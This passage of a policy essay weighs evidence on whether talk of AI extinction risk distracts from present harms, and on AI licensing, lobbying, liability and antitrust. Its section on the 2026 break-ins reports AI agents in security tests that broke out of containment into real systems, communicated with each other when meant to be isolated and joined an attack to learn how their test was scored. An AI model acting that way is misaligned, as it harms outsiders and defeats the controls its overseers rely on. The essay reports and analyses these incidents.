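Swoboda and colleagues ask whether each alleged effect exists, whether talk of existential risk caused it, and whether it would draw effort away from current harms. Funding for generative AI rose almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they think ChatGPT is the simpler explanation for both the funding and the alarm about existential risk. Executives in other industries have long dominated policy debates because of their wealth and power, and tobacco companies did so by playing risks down. As for corporate framing, Google took an image generator offline in 2024 after it produced biased and historically inaccurate pictures, which suggests that companies pay attention to present harm when it embarrasses them. On legislation, they cite California's governor, Gavin Newsom, who signed bills on deepfakes but vetoed one on catastrophic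 risk from the largest models, complaining that it overlooked smaller, specialised systems.

They also doubt the second premise, because worry about one danger of a technology can spread to its other dangers. They concede that a company could cause some distraction if it talked only about abstract future systems and played down current harm. They also concede that there may be real trade-offs in technical work, since removing biased and toxic text from training data helps with present harm but might do nothing about existential risk. They conclude that the claims of distraction are "largely unsupported".

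Their reply is convincing on investment, where the critics had little more than a correlation, but less so elsewhere. The executives in the reconstruction want self-regulation, but Altman asked the Senate for a licensing agency, and the critics feared that legislators would spend their effort on something like it. The California example partly supports the critics too, because the legislature had to pass the bill before the governor could veto it. Lawmakers there evidently spent time on catastrophic risk, though they also spent time on deepfakes.

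The larger difficulty is that critics do not need all four effects. If attention to extreme risk costs present harm a tenth of the effort it would have received, they have a point, though a smaller one than they made in 2023. How much it costs is an empirical question, and the answer may vary between the things that are supposed to run short. The argument contains at least four claims that somebody could test:

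- **Public concern:** people who hear about extreme risk worry less about present harm.
- **Funding:** money for work on extreme risk would otherwise have gone to work on present harm.
- **Legislators' time:** politicians and officials who take up extreme risk do less about present harm.
- **Seats at the table:** a focus on extreme risk brings in company executives and AI safety researchers and leaves out the people whom AI already affects.

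### Public concern

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran the most direct test. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 participants, none of whom took part twice. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 Americans. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, which limited their freedom to pick a favourable result afterwards.

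They divided the participants in each experiment into four groups. Three groups read five headlines, each with a short opening text. One group read about existential threats from AI, another about its immediate dangers and the third about its benefits. The control group read no headlines. They used ChatGPT to rewrite material from real news stories in the style of the New York Times, so that the groups' reading would differ in content but not in tone.

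The participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. In the first experiment, they rated how capable AI was of causing each outcome. Hoes and Gilardi came to suspect that this question mixed up likelihood and impact, so in the second they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be if it happened. They used all three measures in the third. The table shows the effect of reading the existential-risk headlines. The p-values are adjusted for the number of hypotheses tested, and researchers conventionally treat a value below 0.05 as statistically significant.

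| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Effect in points | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | 0.00 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
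| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

People who read headlines about AI catastrophe thought AI more capable of causing one. Most of their ratings of immediate harm also rose slightly, though the only significant change in those ratings was the increase in the first experiment. If the distraction argument held for individuals, the ratings should have fallen.

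The exception is the fall of 0.42 points in the perceived impact of immediate harm, which narrowly missed significance after the adjustment. Critics could reasonably have cited it if not for the third experiment, which was larger and found a small rise. That experiment's published figures imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4 points, which excludes a fall as large as the earlier one. Hoes and Gilardi call their results on immediate harm mixed, so the paper's title is somewhat firmer than the data, but the data provide little support for the critics.

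Participants in the third experiment also rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones and about equal in impact, whichever headlines they had read. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Gilardi concludes that public debate need not be "either-or".

He is probably right about individual opinion. But a rating scale is a poor model of politics, because a participant who gives extinction an eight can still give discrimination a nine, while newspaper space and parliamentary hours are limited. The control group also read nothing about AI, and nobody in the experiment missed an article about biased hiring software because an editor had run one about extinction. The critics feared that kind of displacement, over months.

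Agenda-setting is influence over which subjects get attention at all. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) takes the idea from McCombs and Shaw (1972) and applies it to coverage of AI. A voter can care about wage theft as much as ever in a month when no reporter asks a minister about it. In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) read Hoes and Gilardi's results similarly. They think the experiments count against distraction in individuals but leave open what happens to institutional agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

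Data on what people search for bear a little more directly on agenda-setting. Swoboda and colleagues rely heavily on a 2023 analysis by Grunewald, who works in AI governance and describes himself as closer to the camp that worries about extinction. Using Google search data from January 2022 onwards, he estimated how interest in existential risk affected interest in 14 related subjects, people and organisations, controlling for general interest in AI. For ten of the 14, he could not distinguish the effect from zero. Searches for Emily Bender and for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, rose with interest in existential risk, while searches for copyright and "AI ethics" fell.

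These effects were modest, and Grunewald himself calls the evidence weak. His model assumes that no hidden factor drives both kinds of interest, which is unlikely in a year when AI product launches were constantly in the news. He also found that prominent critics gained Twitter followers at least as fast during the months of extinction headlines as before, but that might only mean that a public dispute attracts followers to everyone involved.

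Extreme risk may not hold the public's attention well enough to distract people from present harm for long. In October 2025, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues tested 18 short messages about AI on 1,063 Americans to find out which would move people to act, for example by signing a petition (*From Catastrophic to Concrete*, 2025). In each of 15 questions, participants chose the most and the least compelling of four messages. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and messages about existential risk came last. Trippenbach and colleagues also found that searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low despite the pause letter, the extinction statement and the Bletchley summit.

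They work for campaign and policy organisations and want the public to demand action on catastrophic risk, so they had no obvious reason to hope for this result. They advise fellow campaigners to talk about jobs and children, hoping that laws passed for those reasons will also reduce the larger danger. Present harm would then draw attention to extreme risk, which is nearly the reverse of what the critics described.

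AI researchers do not seem preoccupied with extinction either. Ananya Karanam of University College London categorized thousands of researchers' written answers about their concerns. She reports that existential risk was not among the ten most common concerns and was the main worry of only 3% of researchers.

### Funding

The two foundations whose grants Grunewald examined kept funding work on present harm in 2023. In 2021, the Ford Foundation had awarded the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years. In August 2023, three months after the extinction statement, it awarded the group $1.33 million over three years. DAIR received $1 million over three years in 2021 and $1.1 million over two years in August 2023. On 1 November, the first day of the Bletchley summit, ten American philanthropies pledged more than $200 million to work on current harms, but set no timetable.

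These figures rule out a sudden collapse but not much else. Foundations can take many months to approve a grant, so officials may have all but decided on some of the August money before May. Ford and the MacArthur Foundation, the other funder Grunewald looked at, were also long-standing supporters of AI ethics and were probably the least likely donors to be diverted. Since money for all AI-related work was growing, an organisation could receive more than before but still less than it would have without the competition.

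Public money is a better place to look for a trade-off. According to Computer Weekly, Sunak said before the summit that Britain had invested £100 million in a new taskforce, and that this was more funding for AI safety than any other country provided. Spending that much on one side of the argument would be evidence of distraction if the Treasury had taken the money from, say, the regulators who enforce discrimination and data-protection law, or had turned down their funding requests because of it. The signatories of the summit letter did not name any such case. On the evidence from 2023, the claim about funding is unproven, and for private grants it looks doubtful.

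### Legislators' time

Joy Buolamwini, founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, warned in October 2023 that putting hypothetical dangers first "shifts the flow of valuable resources and legislative attention". At the end of that month President Biden signed an executive order on AI that covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses as well as the most powerful models. Buolamwini called it quite comprehensive. The order was the first big test in the United States of the critics' claim that a focus on hypothetical dangers distracts legislators, and it counted against that claim.

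Members of Congress also introduced bills that year on workers' rights, privacy technology, deepfakes and election interference. Grunewald counts these as evidence that present harm stayed on the agenda. They are weak evidence, because introducing a bill takes far less time than passing one.

The Bletchley summit is better evidence for the critics. Three of its four round tables on risk dealt with subjects related to extreme risk, and the fourth covered everything from democracy to civil rights and fairness. According to Computer Weekly, Sunak defended this focus by saying that people need not lose sleep over existential risk, but that the summit should concentrate on it because the consequences would be so serious. The organisers said existing domestic and international processes were the best place to address problems such as bias and misinformation.

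Swoboda and colleagues accept this reasoning. They argue that international meetings naturally deal with global problems, and that nobody expects a climate summit to spend its time on habitat loss. But the comparison supports their argument only if somebody is dealing with habitat loss at home, and the signatories of the summit letter believed that nobody was doing the equivalent for AI. In the same announcement, Abby Burke of Open Rights Group pointed out that British public bodies were already using automated systems that exposed citizens to error and bias "on a massive scale".

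*How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that a House of Lords committee shared this worry. The committee judged that fears for human existence were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues, though it declined to rule out catastrophe. Its near-term concerns included cyberattacks, terrorist material and disinformation. The unions and DAIR would have drawn up a somewhat different list.

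Domínguez Hernández and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models*, make the broadest case that official agendas hide documented harm. They reviewed the literature on how foundation models affect individuals, societies and the natural world, compared it with what governments were working on, and found "visibility gaps". They argue that some of the most prominent initiatives in Europe and the United States concentrated on obstacles to adoption, technical safety and catastrophic risk, and did not adequately address harms from the unequal extraction of data, labour and natural resources. Harm to the Kenyan workers who labelled violent text for OpenAI would fall into this gap.

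Their review shows that governments neglected some documented harms, but it doesn't show why. They say three things crowded the agenda, including catastrophic risk and the wish to get businesses and public services using AI. The push for AI use had powerful supporters long before anyone in government spoke of extinction. Without the extinction statement, ministers might still have ignored the people who label data and spent the time on economic growth.

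A proper test would compare committee hearings, agency staff and enforcement cases before and after the spring of 2023, preferably in several countries that differed in how eagerly they took up the frontier agenda. Neither Grunewald nor Swoboda and colleagues attempted this. Without such a comparison, each side has one suggestive case, Bletchley for the critics and the executive order for their opponents.

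### Seats at the table

Verdict's *Workers most affected by AI will be marginalised by UK summit* reported that Matt Clifford, the prime minister's representative for the summit, had announced that only 100 people would be invited because the venue was small. Each place given to a technology executive was therefore unavailable to a union official. The signatories of the summit letter acknowledged that some civil-society groups had been involved but called the selection limited, and they demanded an equal seat for the communities most exposed to harm. Kate Bell, the TUC's assistant general secretary, said in Cantwell-Corn's *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a "missed opportunity"* that "it shouldn't just be tech bros and politicians."

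The choice of subject plausibly influenced who was invited. The people who know most about what the next generation of frontier models might do work for the handful of companies building them. Those companies have less of an advantage when the topic is how companies use software to dismiss warehouse staff, because a union has cases to describe. An official who chooses to discuss future models therefore largely determines who is invited, even without wishing to exclude anyone.

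But technology companies also received many of the invitations when the subject was not extreme risk. Senator Blumenthal opened his May 2023 hearing with present harms, and two of his three witnesses still came from OpenAI and IBM. In the same month, Gebru and other researchers and campaigners signed a letter, quoted in Free Press' *Digital-Justice and Human-Rights Experts from Across the Globe Raise Concerns*, complaining that chief executives and their publicists had defined coverage of technology's risks "for far too long". If the problem was that old, the extinction statement cannot have created it. Swoboda and colleagues make this point about executives in general, and the critics' own letter supports them.

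In September 2024, Blumenthal invited Margaret Mitchell, one of the four authors who had replied to the pause letter, to testify before the Senate Judiciary Committee. Mitchell introduced herself as a researcher in ethical AI whose goals included fairness, inclusion and safety. One witness did not make the debate balanced, but Blumenthal, who had given a platform to warnings about powerful future models, was evidently still willing to hear from people who thought those warnings overdone.

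Of the four claims, this one has the clearest evidence that someone lost out. The focus on extreme risk at Bletchley probably made the exclusion worse. Talk of extinction is much less likely to explain why executives have such easy access to governments in the first place.

### The break-ins of 2026

Moving attention from one problem to another is a distraction only if the second problem deserves it less. The critics therefore had to show that extreme risk deserved less attention than present harm, and in 2023 they usually argued this by calling extreme risk speculative or imaginary. Hanna and Bender, for example, dismissed the "fantasy of all-powerful machines possibly going rogue". At the time, the best evidence against them was laboratory results and some theoretical arguments about systems that did not exist.

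In the summer of 2026, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with little supervision) broke into real computer systems during security tests. OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face, the company where Mitchell was working when she criticised the pause letter. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026), published by METR, which evaluates AI models, found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had been communicating, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored. California has sued OpenAI over the incident.

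Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) described four cases in which the company's own models entered outside systems. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but someone had misconfigured the test and connected it to the internet. Anthropic judged that the models had recklessly discounted the signs that their surroundings were real. Mistaking real systems for simulated ones may not fully explain such behavior. For *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026), the UK AI Security Institute replayed a separate incident and found that the rate of attack did not fall when the model was told that its target was a real person with no connection to the test.

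These incidents show that AI systems, sometimes in large groups, can pursue an assigned task by means their developers did not authorise and act against outsiders who never agreed to take part. Researchers who worried about extreme risk had predicted roughly this behaviour. Swoboda and colleagues, for example, describe how difficult it is to specify what a system should do and how a system is likely to pursue useful intermediate goals that nobody gave it. Half of Hanna and Bender's phrase has aged badly, because machines did go rogue in a limited, literal sense, though they were not all-powerful.

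The incidents do not show that AI is likely to cause human extinction. The agents at Hugging Face were apparently seeking information about a test, and Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in its four cases. The incidents also do not show that an AI system could resist a determined effort to shut it down, or that it could kill large numbers of people. An argument that AI will cause extinction needs both of those steps and several more, and a few break-ins are too little evidence to estimate their probability. People who thought the chance of extinction was one in a thousand should now think it somewhat higher, but how much higher depends on assumptions the incidents do not test.

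These cases also fit the critics' account. Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and their *Stochastic Parrots* colleagues had insisted that responsibility lies with the builders, and here companies ran powerful agents in tests that failed to contain them. The harm to Hugging Face is a present harm, because it is an identifiable victim of a system that already exists. A law that made developers answer for such break-ins would address both present harm and extreme risk.

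As a result, the distraction argument now has to rest on limited time and attention, because critics can no longer dismiss the problem of controlling advanced AI as a fantasy. A legislature with time for one AI bill must still choose between the security of AI agents and the accuracy of police face recognition, but since the break-ins, both are documented problems.

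## Would licensing serve the largest AI companies?

Legislators who accept that AI agents need controlling may still be wary of licences, because OpenAI and Microsoft asked for them and would have been among the first to hold them. The critics of 2023 made three claims about this, often in the same breath:

- **Concentration:** licences cost so much to obtain that they keep new competitors out and leave the market to a few large companies.
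- **Capture:** companies that help to design the rules will weaken them.
- **Shield:** a licence becomes a formality that protects its holder from liability when a product hurts somebody.

Any of these could be true without the others. A strict licence could concentrate the market even if honest regulators enforced it fully. A licence that any company could get by completing paperwork might shield its holders, but it would not keep many rivals out unless the paperwork required a large legal staff.

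### Concentration

A month after Altman's testimony, the Princeton computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) made the fullest case about market concentration. In *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, they pointed out that a few companies already stood to profit most from generative AI. Google, Microsoft and Apple could build it into their products, OpenAI and Anthropic could sell access to their models, and Nvidia could sell the chips. Kapoor and Narayanan argued that the market would become even more concentrated if only licensed companies could build the best models.

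They worried especially about thousands of applications relying on the same model, which they said was already happening with GPT-3.5. Any security flaw or error of judgement in the model is then present in every application. Their example is screening job applicants. Suppose ten employers use ten different tools, each of which wrongly rejects a good applicant one time in five. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten reject her is about one in ten million. If all ten use the same tool and it gives the same answer each time, the chance is one in five. The real chance is probably somewhere in between, since different models are trained on much the same data.

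This is the kind of present harm the accountability groups had in mind, but it is less clear that licensing would make it much worse. GPT-3.5 spread to thousands of applications without any licensing law, and with a licensing threshold of 10^26 operations, employers could have kept choosing among all the smaller models. Kapoor and Narayanan have a better case on speech and opinion, where people may well want the most capable chatbot. They feared that a few developers would decide what a chatbot may discuss and influence the views of a huge number of users.

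Defenders of licensing replied that the cost would fall on companies able to bear it. Anderljung and colleagues note that computing power is expensive, so a developer whose training run crosses a high threshold can probably also afford to comply. This argument works well for a five-person start-up that adapts someone else's model, but less well for a company just below the threshold that wants to challenge OpenAI. Anderljung and colleagues suggest subsidies and other support for such companies. They also want governments to have the power to stop licensed companies from abusing a dominant position, and to support wide access to low-risk, high-benefit AI systems. They give each of these measures about a sentence and don't specify a budget or an agency for any of them.

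Accountable Tech and its partners were similarly suspicious of regimes based mainly on audits. In their zero-trust framework, they wrote that these tend to strengthen industry leaders and "overburden small businesses". They preferred to address concentration directly, for instance by barring the dominant cloud companies from owning large commercial AI models. But they also wanted companies to prove that their AI products, even hiring software, were safe before release. This would impose entry costs on far more companies than a frontier licence would, so the concentration argument applies at least as strongly to their own plan.

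### Can a licence be unenforceable and still keep rivals out?

Kapoor and Narayanan also argued that governments could not enforce a licensing law, because people who want to misuse AI would train models without permission. Regulators could watch data centres for customers who use a great deal of computing power, but the amount needed keeps falling. Between 2012 and 2019, training an image classifier to a fixed standard became 44 times cheaper. At that rate, a training run that costs $100 million would cost a little over $2 million seven years later. They also cited Falcon, one of the best open-source language models of the day, whose developers trained it on 384 Nvidia chips in 60 days. At the cloud prices Kapoor and Narayanan quote, that would cost between $0.8 million and $2.3 million, but they put it below $1 million because bulk buyers usually pay less.

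Some defenders of licensing found it hard to reconcile the claim that licences would not stop people from building models with the claim that they would concentrate the market. They reasoned that a licence could hardly stifle competition unless it stopped people from building models, in which case it would be working.

Both claims can be true if they concern different developers. A start-up with investors, an office and hospitals for customers has to obey the law, while a criminal group can ignore it and a laboratory abroad may not be subject to it. Licensing would then reduce the number of developers but raise the proportion who ignore the rules.

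Tom Wheeler saw something similar as chairman of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which has issued more than three million licences to use the radio spectrum. He writes in his Brookings article that the licences created near-monopolies, whose owners turned economic power into political power. Yet anyone with a laptop and a cheap transmitter could broadcast without a licence, and the commission found one pirate station in the attic of a Brooklyn tenement. Wheeler expects "pirate AI" to be just as easy, because anyone can download an open-source model and modify it.

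The models that people can train cheaply are weaker than the best ones. In 2023 a frontier training run needed thousands of specialised chips, which are hard to hide, so a licence for models of that size would have been fairly easy to enforce. Because companies could not easily have evaded it, the licence would also have been a real barrier to entry. Kapoor and Narayanan allow that a licence limited to the most powerful models might be more feasible, but they think enforcing it would take extraordinary government powers and would work for a few years at most. Once training at a given level became cheap enough to hide, the licence would hold back only law-abiding companies.

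A few years of licensing might be worthwhile if governments used the time to prepare. Anderljung and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme partly relies on frontier models staying expensive. They would put more effort into regulating how people use models and into defences against misuse if millions of people could afford to build a frontier model.

The falling cost of training also makes the threshold hard to set. If legislators leave it at 10^26 operations, small companies stay free of the licence, but better algorithms will eventually allow dangerous models to be trained below the threshold. If they lower it to keep up, as Anderljung and colleagues suggest they might, the licence will cover those models but also a growing number of small companies. A scheme that at first covers five or six giants can therefore come to cover hundreds of firms without anyone having lobbied for the change.

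### Capture, and the lobbying in Brussels

Accountable Tech and its partners make a blunter charge in their zero-trust framework, that industry leaders "publicly echo calls for much-needed regulation" while privately lobbying against meaningful accountability. They offer no documents in support, but TIME had published such documents about seven weeks earlier. *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) drew on records that the magazine had obtained from the European Commission under freedom-of-information rules.

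The dispute was over the European Union's AI Act, then a draft, which reserves its strictest duties for AI classed as high-risk. In June 2022, three OpenAI employees told Commission officials they worried that the category would include general-purpose systems. In September, the company sent a seven-page paper arguing that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system, although customers could put it to high-risk uses. In the paper, OpenAI opposed an amendment that would have classed generative AI as high-risk if people might mistake its output for authentic human work. The company also asked to exempt some employment and education tasks, such as drafting job descriptions and exam questions.

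The text the European Parliament approved in June 2023 did not include the amendment and gave developers of foundation models a shorter list of duties. "They got what they asked for," Sarah Chander of the campaign group European Digital Rights told Perrigo. OpenAI replied that policymakers had requested its views and that it had supported treating foundation models as a separate category.

The records show that OpenAI lobbied for lighter rules, but not how much difference it made, because Microsoft and Google had asked for much the same thing. The accusation of hypocrisy is also slightly weaker because OpenAI sent its paper eight months before Altman asked the Senate for a licensing agency. But in May 2023, the month of his testimony, Altman told reporters in London that OpenAI might leave Europe if it could not comply with the Act. He soon withdrew the threat.

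OpenAI's two positions are largely consistent, which should worry critics more than hypocrisy would. Altman wanted licences only for future models in Washington, while in Brussels his company wanted to keep its existing models out of the strictest category, which covered many uses in hiring and education. OpenAI was willing to accept rules that would bind it later but resisted those that would have bound it much sooner, in fields where people were already complaining of discrimination.

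Kapoor and Narayanan go further and regard the lobbying for licences itself as regulatory capture. They predict that licensed companies would dismiss their critics as outsiders who do not understand the technology. That seems likely, but a company's motives do not determine whether a rule is good. Passengers gain from safety rules that keep out cheap and careless airlines, even though the remaining airlines probably gain too.

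Anderljung and colleagues argue that regulatory capture starts when a regulator knows less about a model than its developer does and has to rely on what the developer says. They want governments to hire people who understand frontier AI, consult independent experts, reassess the rules regularly, and involve many interest groups in writing them. They also want regulators to rotate between posts and to wait before going to work for companies they used to oversee. These precautions are sensible for an agency that already exists, but they would have done little in Brussels, where OpenAI was trying to change the law before such an agency existed.

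Wheeler's experience suggests that the problem continues after the law has passed. Broadcasting licences once came with expectations about fairness, competition and a diversity of voices, but he says these were weakened or abolished at the industry's request. In the Brookings article, he proposes keeping the standards and the agency from Altman's proposal but dropping the licence. The FCC does not license toys, for example, but it required the manufacturer of Tickle Me Elmo, a doll that emits a weak radio signal, to meet its technical limits. Such standards would apply to everyone who offers AI, so no company would hold a privilege worth defending, though companies could still lobby to weaken the standards.

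### A licence as a shield

Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute feared that licensing would become "some sort of superficial checkbox exercise", as she told The Verge in remarks that the institute reproduced. She predicted that companies would announce that they had a licence and understood the harms, then carry on as before without facing "any real liability when these systems go wrong".

Whether a licence protects its holder in court depends on how legislators write the law, and American law has treated medical devices and drugs differently. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a patient sued after a balloon catheter burst inside him during heart treatment. The Supreme Court held that federal approval of the device barred his state-law claims, because the statute on medical devices overrides state requirements that differ from the federal ones. A year later, in *Wyeth v. Levine*, the court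 upheld a jury's award to a musician who had lost part of her arm after a drug injection, even though the FDA had approved the drug's label. The law on drugs had no equivalent clause. Congress could remove much of Myers West's worry by writing into an AI licensing law that a licence is no defence.

A licence could still protect a company informally, because jurors and officials may assume that a government-approved product is safe. A landlord might make the same assumption about a licensed model that screens tenants, although the tests for a frontier licence would not cover discrimination.

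### Licensing after 2023

Altman himself later stopped supporting licensing. In May 2025 he told another Senate committee that a European-style system of approval before release would be disastrous for the United States. His reversal casts some doubt on the claim that licences would reliably protect OpenAI's lead, though by then he may have thought he could avoid regulation altogether.

The following year, according to Mills (2026) in *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026*, President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of 2 June explicitly ruled out mandatory licences before release. It set up a voluntary framework for developers of frontier models to work with federal agencies on national-security assessments.

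In practice the framework may not differ much from licensing. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls it a "de facto" licensing system. As of 13 October the administration had not published it, so outsiders did not know which models it covered or who had access to it. An unpublished scheme is worse for competition than a published one because newcomers cannot prepare for requirements they cannot read. Regulatory capture can also easily go unnoticed under such a scheme.

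The government has also used a different kind of licence against one of the leading companies. Mills reports that in June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed export licences for its Mythos and Fable models, after researchers had found ways around their safeguards. Export licences govern who abroad may receive a model but leave companies free to develop it, so they probably do little to protect a leading company from competitors.

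Members of Congress have looked for ways to stop a dangerous model without licensing every powerful one. A House bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) reports that Senate negotiators were working in September 2026 on a draft that would go further, giving AI companies a duty of care and letting the federal government block unsafe models.

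Under a licence, a company must wait for the government to agree, whereas under a power to block, it may go ahead unless the government objects. A power to block should be cheaper for small companies, provided officials do not demand the same paperwork from everyone before deciding whether to object. But the Senate draft would also override state AI laws. If the override reached laws that let injured people sue, the largest companies would get much of the shield that Myers West feared, even without a licence.

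The EU's final AI Act requires developers of the largest general-purpose models to notify the European Commission and reduce serious risks, but it does not make them wait for permission. China comes closer to licensing. Since 2023 it has required companies to pass a security assessment and file with the authorities before publicly releasing generative AI that could sway opinion. But the Chinese rules mostly concern content and have little to do with the extreme risks Altman described.

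### The slowdown lawsuit of September 2026

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay urging the leading companies to slow down together and put more effort into safety. Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all broadly agreed in public the same day. Six days later, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued the companies in a federal court in California on behalf of a proposed nationwide class of paying customers. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), they allege that the rivals agreed to progress more slowly than they would have under competition, so subscribers will get less for their money.

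The allegations are unproven. The plaintiffs have to show that there was an agreement, and four executives publicly endorsing the same goal does not necessarily amount to one. The plaintiffs also point to a July 2026 statement signed by senior employees of several leading laboratories. The signatories acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" and asked the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). That could be evidence of coordination, but it also explains why people who sincerely want to slow down might need to coordinate, since a company that slows down alone loses customers to the others.

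The plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down on its own, or to companies asking Congress for regulation or even an antitrust exemption. They object to a private agreement between companies, which they call a "shortcut". On their theory, OpenAI and Anthropic could lawfully campaign for a licensing regime that slowed the whole industry, but could not agree with each other to do what that regime would have required.

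The suit also concerns a different harm from the one Kapoor and Narayanan described. A licence keeps new companies out, while a voluntary slowdown binds only the companies that join it and gives others time to catch up. A slowdown would protect the leaders only if the government imposed the same pace on their rivals, or if the leaders used their safety talks to agree on other things, such as prices.

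Officials still suspected the leaders of wanting protection. Amodei had written that the government could help by issuing "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman welcomed the idea of federal safety requirements but said that companies need not wait for an exemption before starting work. Three days after the essay, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said that, in his personal opinion, "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek new regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports the administration's view and describes the companies' request as a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown. A narrow waiver might let laboratories compare safety test results, while a broad one might also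 let them agree on when to release their products, which is much closer to what an ordinary cartel does.

Critics of concentrated power reached a similar conclusion for different reasons. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an exemption a "ruse", but they accept that companies will hold safety talks, and they propose a structure for those talks. In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked its contributors whether antitrust law already allows rivals to cooperate on safety or whether the agencies need to give clearer guidance.

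## Enforcing existing laws first

The subscribers who sued over the slowdown did not need an AI law, because antitrust law already forbids certain agreements between rivals in any industry. Under the first principle of the zero-trust framework, which extends this approach to AI harms in general, the government should vigorously enforce existing laws before anyone designs a new regime.

Accountable Tech and its partners put enforcing existing laws first because they thought it was the quickest way to act. A new agency needs an act of Congress, then a budget, staff and rules, and companies can lobby at every stage while they keep releasing products. Existing agencies had investigators, lawyers and the power to demand documents.

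In a joint statement on automated systems in April 2023, four of those agencies also promised to "vigorously enforce their collective authorities", as CyberScoop quotes them. The four were the FTC, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the laws against job discrimination. They said discrimination could come from skewed data, models too opaque for anyone to check, and designers who misunderstand how people will use their systems. The statement created no new duties, but the agencies warned companies that they would treat a decision made by software like any other.

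### Discrimination, consumer protection, competition and liability

The framework applies the principle to four areas of law. For discrimination, it lists seven statutes, including the Civil Rights Act, the Fair Housing Act and the Americans with Disabilities Act. The list, which is not meant to be complete, omits the Age Discrimination in Employment Act, the main basis for the two best-known cases about hiring software.

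In consumer protection, the FTC can act against deceptive or unfair practices. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. Accountable Tech and its partners particularly liked one FTC remedy, making a company delete algorithms trained on ill-gotten data. In 2021, the FTC ordered Everalbum, a photo-storage app, to delete face-recognition models it had built from customers' pictures without proper consent. Deleting only the pictures would have let Everalbum keep what the models had learned from them. The remedy suits a small model built from one company's photographs, but it would be much harder to justify for a model like GPT-4 if the offending data were a tiny fraction of the training text.

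The competition part covers conduct such as exclusive dealing and tying, which means selling one product only to customers who also take another. Antitrust law can reach new technology, but slowly. The Justice Department sued Google over its search monopoly in October 2020. In September 2025, a judge barred Google from making exclusive distribution contracts for its search engine and its Gemini chatbot, which did not exist when the case began.

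The last part concerns Section 230, a 1996 law under which an online service is not legally the publisher of information that someone else provides. If a user posts a libel on Facebook, the victim can usually sue the user but not Facebook. Accountable Tech and its partners argue that this should not protect generative AI, and they note that the legislators who wrote the law agree. The text supports them, since it treats anyone responsible even "in part" for creating information as a provider of it. A company could reply that its model only repackages what other people wrote, which is plausible when a chatbot summarises a web page but not when it invents a crime and attributes it to a real person. In the framework, the groups ask officials to file briefs in private lawsuits that raise such questions, which would let officials influence the law without waiting for Congress.

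### What a rejected job applicant has to prove

Suppose a Black accountant applies for a job she is qualified to do. The employer runs every application through a vendor's ranking software, and an hour later she receives a form rejection. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act forbids employers from discriminating by race, so she may have a claim.

A job applicant who wants to sue for discrimination must first complain to the EEOC within 180 days, or 300 in most states. The deadline normally runs from the rejection, even if she doesn't know that software was involved. The EEOC can investigate and sue on her behalf. If it doesn't sue, it can give her a notice allowing her to do so within 90 days.

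One option for a Black applicant is to claim intentional discrimination, but she must prove that the employer treated her worse because of her race. The employer will answer that the software gave her a low score, which may be true but does not explain why the score was low. If nobody meant the software to penalise Black applicants, she will probably lose.

Her other option is to claim disparate impact, which Fisher Phillips' *Discrimination Lawsuit Over Workday's AI Hiring Tools Can Proceed as Class Action* describes as a theory that requires no proof of intent. A claim of this kind has three stages:

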